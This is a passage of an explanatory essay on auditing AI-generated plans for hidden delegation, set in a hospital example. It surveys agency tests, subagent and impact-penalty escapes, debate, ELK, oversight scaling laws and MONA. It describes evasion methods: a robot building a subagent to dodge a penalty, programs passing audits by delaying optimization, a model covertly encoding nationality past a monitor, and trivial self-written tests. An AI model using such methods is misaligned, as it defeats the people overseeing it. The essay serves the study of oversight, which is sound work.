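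Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. Suppose an experimenter now puts the cheese on the right only one time in ten. The two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has had time to notice starts to choose left.

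To test whether a mouse is an agent, Kenton and colleagues change a *mechanism*, which is the rule that determines a value, such as the probability that the cheese is on the right. They keep the change in place over many trials and check whether the mouse's own mechanism, the rule by which it chooses, changes in response. If it does, the mouse is an agent. Moving the cheese once, after the mouse has formed its habits, is not enough, because this changes only a single value and gives the mouse no chance to adapt.

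The same experiment separates two programs in the hospital. One adds a doctor whenever last week's queue passed forty patients. The other tries changes to the rota and keeps those that shortened the wait. Both react if someone enters a false figure of fifty patients, so that reaction doesn't show which program is an agent. Suppose the auditor runs both in two simulated hospitals. In the first, an extra morning doctor shortens the wait. In the second, an extra doctor orders so many scans that the wait gets longer. The program with the forty-patient rule responds to the same report in the same way in both hospitals, so in the second it keeps adding doctors while the queue grows. The other program learns to add doctors in the first hospital and remove them in the second, so it is an agent.

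Kenton and colleagues also test what an agent is trying to achieve. First, they cut the connection between the mouse's choice and where it ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to the odds of where the cheese will be, it had been choosing for the result. Next, they restore that connection and make getting the cheese independent of the mouse's position. The mouse stops responding to how slippery the ice is, which shows that its position mattered only as a means to the cheese.

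This would be useful in the hospital, where an executor may be trying to shorten the recorded wait instead of the real one. In the simulation, the auditor can make the recorded figure independent of how long patients really wait. If the rota program then stops responding to how shifts affect real waits, it was responding to them only because they changed the recorded figure.

### Where the system ends

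A thermostat alone is not an agent by this test. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known its heater would cool the room, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They say the same of most programs trained by trial and error, because a program's behaviour is fixed after training, and only the training process would have responded if the program's actions had led to different effects.

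A frozen rota program can still do what an optimizer would do. If the supplier trained it on hospitals where fewer registration clerks meant shorter recorded waits, it will cut the clerks here too, and the two simulated hospitals won't reveal an agent. The auditor therefore has to check how the supplier chose the program, as well as how it assigns shifts.

Applied strictly, however, this would make every step an agent, because the planner would have written "buy twelve beds" instead of "buy ten beds" if ten had worked less well. A practical boundary for the system includes only those who can still change the step after the board has approved it. That includes a supplier who sends monthly updates, but it includes the planner only if the staff are going to call it again.

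The choice of variables matters for the same reason. Kenton and colleagues warn that if a model leaves out a decision, their method labels the decision's direct effects as decisions. An auditor who leaves the contractor out of the diagram may therefore conclude that the rota itself makes choices. Kenton and colleagues also prove that the method finds the right agents under five assumptions, including that every agent chooses the best option in every situation. No hospital employee does that, and an executor who adapts slowly or badly may look like one who does not adapt at all.

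Part of the team later criticised its own definition in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) for never specifying what makes something a mechanism. One can describe the mouse with or without mechanisms, and the method finds an agent only if the description includes them. The rota program that learns has the same problem. Its rule changes between the two simulated hospitals if its weeks of learning count as forming the rule, but stays fixed if they count as information that the program reads. An auditor can settle this with a convention of their own choosing, such as giving every program twenty simulated weeks to learn before comparing its responses.

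MacDermott and colleagues also object that the test gives only a yes or a no and is hard to apply in practice. Their alternative measures how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a goal than by assuming that it acts at random. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, one that goes there 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0. A system that cannot affect a goal always scores 0 for that goal. The score describes how a system behaved in the situations observed and may not hold elsewhere. This is a serious drawback for an audit, because the board wants to know what the program will do during a strike.

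*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively from either a system's behaviour or its internal workings. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives one reason why behaviour is not enough. An agent on a grid may miss its goal while still pursuing it, because it is mistaken about where things are. A rota program that misreads the report could likewise fail the auditor's experiment while still searching for the shortest wait.

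These objections would defeat the test if the hospital meant to ban everything it identified as an agent, but they matter less if the auditor only uses it to find steps that need a closer look. People nearly always count as agents, because they change course when told that their actions have other effects. The hospital can't do without people, so the auditor has to judge how much each step leaves them to decide.

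### Four steps under audit

Suppose a new hospital plan contains these steps:

- "Buy ten beds for the short-stay ward by 1 March."
- "Run the supplier's rota program every Sunday night."
- "Set up an improvement office with three staff and £200,000. It tries two changes a fortnight and keeps the better one, until waits average 120 minutes."
- "Each week, follow the best available advice on shortening waits."

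All four steps pass a word filter that blocks code, the planner's name, and the words *software*, *system*, *agent* and *optimize*. The auditor fills in the table by calling the supplier and by asking who holds which permissions.

| | Ten beds | Rota program | Improvement office | Best advice weekly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor | Purchasing clerk | Supplier's current version | Three employees | Staff who obey an unnamed adviser |
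| Would it act differently if the effects on waits were different? | No, the order is for ten beds | Yes, it keeps changes that shorten waits | Yes | Unknown, but a good adviser would |
| Goal | Ten beds delivered | Shortest recorded wait | Recorded average of 120 minutes | Shorter waits |
| Feedback | Delivery note | Weekly waiting-time report | Two trials a fortnight | Whatever the adviser gets to see |
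| Resources | £20,000 | Every shift on the rota | £200,000 and the departments' routines | Anything the advice calls for |
| Duration | Until delivery | No end date | Until the target is met | No end date |
| Further delegation | None | Supplier can replace the program remotely | Office can hire contractors | The whole step consists of it |
| Who can stop it | Purchasing manager | Nobody named | The board | Nobody named |
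| Word filter | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Audit | Permit | Bound | Bound | Reject as written |

The clerk who buys the beds is a person and would switch suppliers if one raised its prices. But the clerk's choices concern price and delivery, and ordinary purchasing rules already limit them. The audit shows only that buying ten beds does not put anybody new in charge of the queue, not that buying them is a good idea.

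The rota program needs the most changes. The auditor might limit it to moving four shifts a week by an hour each, require a minimum number of nurses on every ward at night, restrict the program to one version, and end the arrangement after six months. A duty manager should be able to restore the previous week's rota without asking the supplier.

The improvement office can keep its target under the limits on routines and duration suggested earlier if the board must also approve any hiring and any work the office hands to an AI agent.

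The weekly advice fails at the first stage because nobody yet knows who the best adviser will be. In a replacement step, the hospital's bed manager might give advice only on shifts and discharge times, and a head nurse would make the decision. The board could then consider a change of adviser as a new step.

### Why the hospital cannot simply ban subagents

A shorter rule would forbid any plan that creates an agent. In *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015), Stuart Armstrong explains why such a rule is hard to write. His first example is a shutdown button, which does not stop the *subagents* that a machine has created to carry on its task. Other restrictions fail in the same way. An AI that is allowed only a certain amount of computing time can use it to build a subagent that has no such limit.

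Designers would have to define subagents before they could forbid them. Armstrong asks whether a corporation counts as one, or an employee, or a thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally exchange messages. A pile of rocks with water running through it might be a work of art or a slow computer, and an idea that spreads through a population might turn everyone into a subagent.

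The best definition Armstrong found is that subagents are intelligences that react and can plan. One could detect them by their tendency to cancel out chance events. A meteor heading for Earth should have an enormous effect on the future, so if something diverts it, a subagent probably noticed it and acted. But an AI that knew this definition would program its subagents to avoid reacting in whatever way the designers had specified. The definition might also have flaws. Armstrong imagines an alien on an asteroid that will take over the solar system only if it detects no subagent on Earth, which would reverse the test's result.

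Kenton's definition also relies on reactions, so it has the same weakness. A program that recognised the auditor's simulations could delay its search until after installation. There is no reason to expect this of current rota packages. The weakness would become serious if the planner ranked thousands of programs by predicted waiting times and kept only those that had passed the audit, because this would favour programs that pass by delaying their search.

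One reader suggested that banning the creation of other superintelligences would be easier than banning all subagents. Armstrong asked how anyone would do that, and whether the reader meant a limit on the AI's motives or a physical one. He thought a physical limit more likely. A hospital is better placed than the designers of a superintelligence, because it controls the accounts and permissions any subagent would need.

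### A robot that escapes an impact penalty

If nobody can define subagents, designers might penalise large effects instead, whoever causes them. One such penalty, called *attainable utility*, measures an agent's power by its ability to achieve various goals. It penalises any action that changes that ability compared with doing nothing.

Armstrong's *Appendix*, a post subtitled "how a subagent could get powerful", tests the idea on a robot in a long corridor. The robot earns a reward if a blue button at the far end goes down. Along the corridor are alcoves with teleporters, and a robot that enters one can jump anywhere from then on. This stands for becoming very powerful, and the penalty is supposed to prevent it. The designers define the penalty through a red button that a robot can reach only by teleporting. If the robot is k moves from the nearest teleporter and each move reduces the value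 of a later reward by 10 per cent, its ability to press the red button is

V = 0.9ᵏ⁺¹.

V is 0.73 when the robot is two moves from a teleporter, 0.81 when it is one move away, and 0.66 when it is three moves away. The robot is penalized for changing V in either direction, so if the penalty is heavy enough, it zigzags down the corridor, staying exactly two moves from a teleporter. It reaches the blue button without ever gaining the power to teleport, as the designers wanted.

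Then Armstrong lets the robot build a second robot from nearby materials. While it works, it stays two moves from a teleporter, so V does not change and it incurs no penalty. Once the second robot is running, the first does nothing forever. The penalty compares the first robot's action with doing nothing, so from then on the penalty is always zero. The second robot walks straight into a teleporter and jumps to the blue button. The first robot prefers building the second robot to walking whenever the walk would take at least three turns longer than the construction.

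In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), Armstrong explains why the penalty does not detect what happened. It measures what the first robot could do if it tried to reach the red button. The builder can program the second robot to leave that ability unchanged while the first robot is trying, and to act without restriction the rest of the time. Since the first robot never tries, the second robot is never restricted.

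To add the second robot's power to the penalty, the designers would have to recognise the robot as an agent. Armstrong compares it to a boulder rolling past the red button. The robot's program stops it from turning towards the button, just as the boulder's momentum does, so it is hard to say why only the robot should count as having the power to press the button.

The first robot avoids the penalty only by giving up control of the second. If it could shout "go south" and the second robot would obey, its ability to press the red button would rise, and it would incur the penalty. Such a penalty therefore favours creating agents that their creator cannot command, which a hospital would not want.

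One version of the penalty does prevent some delegation. It applies to losses of ability, measured against a world in which the robot had never acted. If the robot owns the only pair of legs, giving them to an independent successor incurs the penalty, because the robot could then no longer reach the red button. It can still give them to an obedient successor without a penalty. Armstrong also found that the trick doesn't depend on subagents. A robot that disables its own steering can pass close to the red button without a penalty, because it can no longer turn towards the button.

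Armstrong worked out these escapes by hand in small invented worlds. They show that an impact penalty can fail, but they don't show how often a real system would find one. One reader doubted that the argument applied to penalties based on a very broad set of goals, such as every weighted sum of the pixels in a camera image. Armstrong conceded that more goals mean more constraints, but pointed out that a capable agent in a richer world also has more ways to satisfy them.

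At the hospital, an audit has to look at what each executor could do, because the planner's own powers may never change. Suppose the designers penalise the planner for any plan that increases its own access to the rota. The improvement office gives the planner no access, so the penalty is zero even if the office rearranges every ward.

### Limits instead of a ban

The audit can avoid most of the trouble with definitions by forbidding only discretion beyond stated limits, rather than all delegation. The rule "Nobody may move more than four shifts a week" applies to a clerk, a contractor or a program, so the hospital can enforce it without deciding which of them is an agent. Some discretion will always remain, and the limits determine how much harm it can do.

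Limits need to apply to what people want to protect, as well as to the executor. If the limit of four shifts applies only to the improvement office, the office can hire a contractor who moves another twenty. The same problem arises with Armstrong's AI with limited computing time. Tomašev and colleagues recommend that an executor who delegates should pass on only the permissions needed for the smaller task. A limit on the total number of shifts moved across the whole rota is stronger still, because it holds however many executors there are.

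The hospital still has to know what to limit. If nobody thinks of the registration desk, a tight limit on shifts may push the office towards moving it. Armstrong makes the same point about impact penalties, which help until somebody finds an influence that the definition left out. The audit record reduces this danger because it lists an executor's resources, so the auditor can ask what would happen if the executor made full use of each one.

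An audit can also compare whole plans. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that two plans for the same task can require very different authority. Suppose the improvement office would bring waits down to 118 minutes, while five fixed changes to shifts and discharge times would bring them down to 127. Even with only the permissions it needed, the office would have far more authority than the fixed changes require. The paper recommends weighing authority against quality when choosing among plans, before anyone grants permissions. Where the two conflict, the result may be a short list of adequate plans with their trade-offs. The board can then decide whether nine minutes are worth an office with power over four departments, which it could not do if the planner returned only the plan with the shortest predicted wait.

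### Enforcing the limits while the plan runs

A limit that exists only in the plan is still only wording. The supplier's program may not apply a written limit of four shift changes, and the office may forget it by autumn. Rota software can block the fifth change, a separate bank account can cap the office's spending at £200,000, and passwords that expire on 31 December can enforce an end date. The audit record specifies what the monitor should count, but the audit still needs the monitor because its predictions about executors will sometimes be wrong.

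Checking one action at a time is not enough. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows this with an example from software maintenance. An agent may select an unreviewed version of a program, record a review of it, and then send customers to that version, but if it skips the review, customers reach unreviewed code. The last action is the same in both cases, so a list of approved actions has to allow it both times or forbid it both times. In the hospital, lending a ward's night nurse to the emergency department and admitting six more patients to that ward may each be fine, but doing both on the same night should require the head nurse's approval.

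The goal can also drift. In Zhu and Wang's example, the agent replaces its task with an easier one that counts as finished when the website responds. An office does the same when it replaces "patients wait less" with "the recorded wait is lower", even though every change it makes may be on the approved list.

Their remedy is to require permission for any change of goal. Before an agent adds, replaces or delegates a subgoal, it must submit a structured description. A separate program checks that the new goal allows nothing that the original task did not, including in resources, duration and remaining obligations. The program checks each action again just before the action takes effect. The agent cannot gain authority through anything it writes in ordinary prose.

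Zhu and Wang tested this approach on 48 tasks that drifted out of bounds and 48 harmless counterparts. The approach prevented every forbidden outcome and completed every harmless task. A rival method that tracked only the sequence of actions stopped all the bad sequences, but it let 11 of the drifted tasks finish because their violations involved something else, such as the resources used or out-of-date evidence. These results support recording more than a list of actions in the audit.

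The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because Zhu and Wang wrote the test cases for their own mechanism, in a small world where a program can list every possible action. They assume that every important effect passes through the checker, but a change to a paper rota would not. They also leave it to someone else to turn an English request into a structured task, which in a hospital is most of the work.

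### The cost of false alarms

Nearly every useful plan delegates something, so an auditor who treats all delegation as suspicious will mostly raise false alarms. Suppose the hospital group audits 1,000 steps a year. In 800 of them, somebody can choose how to carry out the step, and ten of those 800 would do serious harm. Rejecting all 800 would stop those ten, but also 790 that would have benefited patients. Giving each of the 800 a full two-hour audit would take 1,600 hours, about a year's work for one person.

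A person who investigates 80 alarms to find one real problem may also stop reading carefully. Tomašev and colleagues ask how many AI agents one expert can supervise without too much fatigue or too many errors, and note that the answer depends on the task. They suggest exempting tasks from the elaborate checks if they are short, predictable and unimportant enough, because the checks could take more effort than the tasks are worth.

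With such a floor, the hospital could let 700 routine steps through under standing limits and spend 200 hours on the other 100. This works only if the harmful steps are among the 100. A planner that ranks plans by predicted waits could choose a plan of fifty small steps, each below the floor, that together hand over the rota. The standing limits therefore have to cover totals across steps as well.

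Wrongly limiting a step does less harm than wrongly rejecting it. If the auditor needlessly limits a harmless rota program to four shifts a week, waits come down more slowly, but if the auditor rejects it, they may not come down at all. During an influenza outbreak even a day's delay for an audit could hurt patients, so the board might agree in advance on what a duty manager may authorise at once, such as borrowing up to six nurses for a week. This advance approval suits changes that staff can reverse the next morning, but not cancelled operations, because a patient cannot recover an extra month spent waiting for surgery.

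## Whether auditors can judge plans they could not have written

An audit is only as good as the auditor's predictions about what each step will cause. For an order of ten beds they are easy to make. Suppose the next plan contains this step:

> Put up a screen in the staff canteen that shows each ward's average discharge time.

The executor is an electrician, who would put up the same screen whatever its effect on the queue, so the auditor permits the step. But the planner ranked this plan first because it predicts that the ward managers will start competing for the top of the list. Within a month, ten managers will be trying ways to empty beds before noon, and some of these will send patients home too early. The plan delegates to the managers without stating it, because the screen gives them a goal and regular feedback and leaves them to choose the means.

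An auditor who has seen the effects of league tables might foresee this, but a more capable planner could rely on a pattern in people's behaviour that no auditor has noticed.

### Yudkowsky's claim

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who took part in the 2012 debate about tool AI, argued in 2022 that auditors will always be in this position with the plans that matter most. His essay, now available in an edited version as *AGI Ruin* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concerns *pivotal acts*, which are actions large enough to stop anyone from building an AI that destroys the world.

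If people cannot already carry out such an act, an AI's plan for it must use something they don't know, if only that this series of actions leads to the desired result. They therefore cannot work out from their own knowledge everything else the actions will do. An AI whose plans they could fully foresee would be much weaker than they are in that field. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable" and safe to use once checked. He compares the auditor to someone in the thirteenth century who sees a correct design for an air conditioner but cannot tell from it why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physical laws that nobody knew at the time.

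He doubts that a second AI could do the checking. In one of his examples, an AI designs microscopic machines and hides the code for a new superintelligence in the design. The new superintelligence would divide the universe between the designer and the AI that checks the design. Only a superhuman checker could recognise this extreme form of hidden delegation, and it would gain by letting the design through.

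The argument is convincing if auditors must foresee every effect of a plan, but they can check for delegation without doing so. Even if the board doesn't know why moving a shift to 11:00 shortens the queue, it can see that the move puts nobody new in charge. A hospital can also try a plan in one department for a month, much as the thirteenth-century owner could have run the air conditioner in a shed, whereas nobody can test a pivotal act that way. But a trial shows only the effects that appear before it ends, and one month might be too short for the ward managers to begin cutting corners.

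### Whether checking is easier than devising

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano also accepts that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, but he is much more optimistic about checking. John Wentworth, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, guesses that most of the difference between his expectations and Christiano's comes from Christiano's belief that people can generally verify solutions easily.

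The two argued about this in the comments on Wentworth's post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. Wentworth observed that the usual examples, such as testing a password instead of guessing it, come from a class of problems defined by how easy their answers are to check. His counterexample was the halting problem, since anyone can write a program that halts but no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it halts.

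Christiano replied that people can review a paper with less work than it takes to write one, and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. In his view, the halting problem shows only that borderline cases are hard. Someone who orders a pile of sand more than six inches tall and receives one of 6.0000001 inches can ask for a taller pile instead of finding a better ruler. Someone who receives a program and cannot tell whether it halts can send it back. The hospital's board could likewise return any plan it cannot follow.

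Wentworth answered that asking again does not help against an opponent who looks for cases that fool the checker. He thought reviewing papers seems easy because nothing terrible happens when a reviewer misses an error, and that hardly anyone would feel competent to review if a missed error meant a death sentence. Christiano replied that nobody would then be competent to write papers either, and that handing work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching fraud.

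Whether a meaningful chance of catching a bad plan is enough depends on how much harm a plan can do before the planner is caught. Suppose a planner submits a bad plan every week and the audit has a 30 per cent chance of catching each one. On average, the hospital would catch the planner after 3.3 weeks, having carried out two or three bad plans. It can tolerate that if the plans move shifts, but not if one of them permanently closes an operating theatre.

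Christiano's best argument is that a flaw can be much easier to confirm than to find. It is very hard to tell whether a program has a security hole, but usually easy to confirm a correct report of one, so another AI could do the searching. He asked for examples of flaws that people would struggle to recognise even after an explanation. Some winning entries from a contest for deceptive C programs did not qualify, because laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once it was pointed out. Wentworth thought this weak evidence, since people would mostly fail to notice the examples Christiano was asking for. Christiano suggested looking for flaws that take an hour to confirm, then ten hours, then a hundred.

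The canteen screen supports Christiano. Once a critic says "the ward managers will compete", the board understands the danger and can ask the managers. But the board also wants to know when a plan has no such flaw, and the critic's silence does not establish that. One commenter on Wentworth's post gave the example of a plan that might contain a hidden message. Anyone who finds the message can point to it, but nobody can show its absence that way. The commenter suspected that it could be even harder to tell whether a series of actions is the first half of an attempt to take over the world.

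### Eliciting latent knowledge

If the planner chose the screen because the ward managers will compete, it must have predicted in some form that they would. The hospital could therefore train it to answer audit questions, such as "Will this plan put anyone new in charge of discharging patients?" In 2021 Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu explained in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* why the answers might be useless.

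In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. A thief could take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the lens. The AI's internal prediction may include the theft, while a person who looks at the footage believes the diamond is safe. The owners train a part of the AI, called the *reporter*, to say whether the diamond is still there, but they can train it only on cases where they know the answer themselves.

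Suppose the hospital does the same with 10,000 old plans that auditors have judged. A reporter can get full marks either by translating the planner's own predictions into English or by working out what an auditor would conclude. As long as the auditors were right, both methods give the same answer for all 10,000 plans, so the training data does not favor either one. The methods disagree about the canteen screen, where the translation is "yes" and the simulated auditor's answer is "no".

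Mistakes in the training answers make this worse. If the auditors misjudged 300 of the plans, an honest translation loses marks on all 300, while a perfect simulation of the auditors loses none. MIRI's essay argues more generally that human raters err in regular, predictable ways, so the best predictor of their answers also predicts their errors.

The hospital could add plans that fooled its auditors at first and whose real effects came out a year later. These would penalise a reporter that simulates a hurried auditor, but not one that simulates an auditor with a year to investigate, and that reporter would still conceal anything the investigation misses. Christiano, Cotra and Xu wanted a method that would work even in the worst case. They considered several other remedies, such as favouring reporters that need less computation, and for each they described a case in which it could fail. Nobody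 has shown that ordinary training usually produces a reporter that simulates an auditor, and for some questions, repeating a prediction may be simpler than modelling a person.

Even an honest reporter would be unable to answer some questions. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) considers a system that may answer "don't know" but is never wrong, and proves that people who assume it is never wrong can settle some question that it cannot. As in the halting proof, the example is a program that uses the system to check whether the program itself will stop, and runs forever if the answer is yes. That answer would be wrong, so people who trust the system know that it will never give it, and conclude that the program stops. The paper extends the result to planning problems. Few hospital plans depend on their own auditor's verdict, so this limit matters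 little in practice, but it means that a reporter that never answered "don't know" could not be fully reliable.

### Debate and obfuscated arguments

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed another aid in 2018, in which two AI systems argue about the plan in front of a human judge. The planner might claim that the screen changes nobody's decisions. Its opponent replies that ward managers will discharge patients earlier to move up the list. The planner answers that managers have no say over discharge, and the opponent cites the hospital rule that gives them one. The judge now only has to look up the rule. The opponent chooses which claim to pursue at each turn, so the judge can find the flaw without understanding the whole plan.

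This fails if the opponent knows that an argument has a flaw but can't find it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate such an *obfuscated argument* with prime numbers. Suppose x is the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long. A quick test shows both debaters that x is not prime, but no known efficient method finds its factors. A dishonest debater claims that x is prime, divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges, and asserts that none of them contains a factor. At least one of these assertions is false, but the opponent can only guess which range to challenge, and must guess again when the debater divides that range into ten smaller ones. Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that arguments of this kind arose by themselves in debate experiments.

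A planner could likewise split the claim that a plan delegates nothing into a thousand claims, each about how one member of staff will react. The opponent may be sure that somebody will start to optimize without knowing who.

### The prover-estimator protocol

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the opponent's task. An AI called Alice, the prover, still breaks claims into smaller ones. Another called Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw and only gives probabilities. The debate goes as follows:

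1. Alice states whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives a probability p that it is.
2. Alice says whether p is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims that together decide it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the possible combinations of answers to the subclaims.
4. A computer draws one combination at random according to Bob's probabilities and works out whether it makes the claim true (m = 1) or false (m = 0).
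5. Alice picks a subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with Bob's probability for that subclaim as the new p. In the last round, a person's judgement replaces the random draw.

In each round Alice earns, and Bob loses, an amount proportional to

s · (m − p),

where s is 1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if Alice said "too high", and 0 otherwise. Suppose Bob gives the claim a probability of 0.9, but Bob's figures for the subclaims imply only 0.6. If Alice says "too high", the expected reward is 0.3. So Alice profits from finding an inconsistency in Bob's figures and correctly saying in which direction it lies.

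Suppose exactly one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob can be certain that the main claim is false and still give each subclaim a 0.9 probability of being true. Alice will probably pick a true subclaim, and Bob's probability for it is off by only 0.1. If Alice hides the flaw in the same way again, the error in the next round is at most about 0.01. Alice therefore gains almost nothing from obfuscation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can limit Alice's gain in this way, on average, against any Alice, with computing power not much greater than hers.

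An honest Alice can win only if her argument is *stable*. This means that if each answer to a subclaim changes with a probability of at most ε, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ · ε, for some small number ρ. In one of the paper's examples, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Overturning that majority requires discrediting a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are. The protocol rejects true claims if Alice can find only unstable arguments for them. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem false, and three of the present authors found and corrected the error.

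Stability is a problem for plan audits. "None of these forty steps delegates" is false if a single step does, so ρ is 40, equal to the number of subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues promise less work than checking the entire argument only when ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims. The hospital could make the judgment of each step more stable by asking for overlapping evidence, such as the list of permissions, the contract and a simulation. If all three show that a step is harmless and the board goes by the majority, two would have to be wrong to change the conclusion, so ρ is 1.5. But the claim about the whole plan still requires all forty steps to pass.

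The theorem also covers only questions for which either answer has a proof that people could check with enough time. The question of who holds the password to the rota meets this condition, but nobody can prove in advance how ten ward managers will react to a screen. Since Bob's guarantee is an average over questions, training would have to use the plans that the planner ranks highest. The theorem is about idealised debaters, so it does not show how well a trained model would find hidden delegation in an actual plan.

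### Oversight across a capability gap

Experiments can show how an overseer's success changes as the overseen system gets stronger. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or stop a "Houdini". They rated the players as chess players are rated, with *Elo* points. If the Guard's rating in a game is G and Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability

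1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A Guard 400 points behind in the game therefore wins one time in eleven. Engels and colleagues also gave each model a general rating, taken from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They then measured how a model's rating in each game rises with its general rating, and estimated how often oversight would succeed if Houdini were 400 general points ahead:

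| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers find the one killer among them by discussion | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right after three rounds | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malfunction in a short program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

A debate judge who guesses at random is right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games, so debate's much better figure can't be compared directly with the rest. Encouragingly, stronger judges did better in debate, and stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. Studies from 2024 had already found that talking to a stronger model can make a judge more accurate.

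Of the four, Backdoor Code is the most similar to searching for hidden delegation. The attacking model changes a program so that it still passes its tests but gives a wrong answer to one chosen input. The Guard reads the program without its comments and decides whether it is suspicious. Stronger attackers won more often, but mainly because more of their backdoors worked. The Guard was no more likely to miss a working backdoor when a stronger model had written it.

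Engels and colleagues extrapolated the 10 per cent by fitting straight lines to the ratings and assuming that the lines continue. In the actual games, even the strongest attackers did barely better than 50 per cent against the weakest Guards.

The estimates also cover chains of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every check has to succeed, so the success rates multiply. Suppose that Guard and Houdini are evenly matched at equal general ability, and that each point of general ability is worth one point in the game. A single check across a 400-point gap succeeds 9 per cent of the time, while two checks across 200-point gaps succeed 24 per cent of the time each, or 6 per cent together. If the task gives Guard a 600-point advantage at equal ability, one check succeeds 76 per cent of the time and a chain of two 83 per cent. A hospital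 that has a middling AI audit the planner, and a person audit the middling AI, therefore gains only if the audit is easier than the deception. Limits on permissions and spending help to make the audit easier.

These games differ greatly from an audit of a real plan. Engels and colleagues told the models to cheat, used models such as GPT-4o that newer ones have since surpassed, and had another language model decide who won the wargames. They say the backdoors were often obvious to people. A backdoored program gives a wrong answer as soon as someone runs it on the input that triggers the backdoor, but testing the ward managers' competition takes a month in a hospital. Engels and colleagues also warn that capable debaters might work together to deceive the judge, which is Yudkowsky's worry about AI checkers.

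### Approval before the results are known

The aids described so far try to bring the auditor up to the planner's level. The training method in *MONA*, discussed earlier as a way to keep a planner's horizon short, instead confines the planner to plans the auditor can judge. Ordinary trial-and-error training rewards a system for the outcome of a whole series of steps. In MONA, the reward for each step combines its immediate score with an overseer's opinion of how useful the step will be later. The overseer gives that opinion without seeing what the step led to.

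In one experiment on hidden messages, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the invented data, the applicant's cash flow pointed to the right decision 70 per cent of the time, and nationality always did. After ordinary training, the model almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality. It had learned to describe the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and nothing else, its score fell sharply. The model trained with MONA did not signal nationality through its wording, and its score stayed at about the highest level possible without knowing the nationality.

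Nobody had suggested a code to the model, which makes this result more worrying than those of the earlier experiments with hidden reasoning, where researchers supplied the code.

In another experiment, the model wrote ten tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, so its programs passed them but failed better tests that the researchers had hidden. With MONA, the model scored lower on its own tests and higher on the hidden ones.

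The protection works only if the overseer's approval does not depend on results. The researchers tried basing approval on a simulation, in which a fixed copy of the model finished the task and the score depended on the quality of the loan decision. The model went back to encoding nationality. A board that rated each step by a simulator's predicted waiting times would make the same mistake. If the board rates the canteen screen on its apparent merits, the planner gains nothing from an effect on ward managers that no board member foresees.

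In exchange, the hospital would give up good plans that nobody understands. MONA gives the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, which experts took for a blunder until they saw it win. A planner trained this way could probably not learn such a move. This agrees with Yudkowsky's argument, because the planner becomes checkable by giving up plans its overseers cannot understand. MONA considers this sacrifice unnecessary for current systems.

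A forty-step plan delivered in one answer also counts as a single step in training, and MONA does not prevent tricks that fit within a single step, so the planner could still learn to write plans that merely look good. To prevent this, the hospital would have to let the planner propose one step at a time, each small enough for the board to judge accurately. The MONA experiments used two-step tasks and a small grid on which a simulated robot pushes blocks past a camera. None tested whether overseers can rate the steps of a plan that staff will carry out over a year.

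### A predictor that estimates harm

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his team, proposes an auditor with no goals of its own. One part of this *Scientist AI* produces theories to explain the available data, and another uses them to calculate the probability of an answer. As a guard, it would estimate how likely a proposed action is to cause various harms, and the action would go ahead only if each estimate was below a limit set by people. The hospital might ask for the probability that a plan will send patients home too early, and block the plan if that probability is above 1 per cent.

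The design is relevant to the problem of latent knowledge because its training treats what people say as something to explain, not to imitate. If auditors called a plan harmless, one possible explanation is that they never thought of the ward managers, so the predictor can distinguish what the auditors believe from what will happen. A commenter on a forum post about the paper objected that several theories may fit all the data and still give different answers to questions that nobody can check. A very capable system could choose among them without anyone noticing. According to the paper, more computing power should bring the system closer to a single best solution, but better data might be needed to reveal some aspects of the world.

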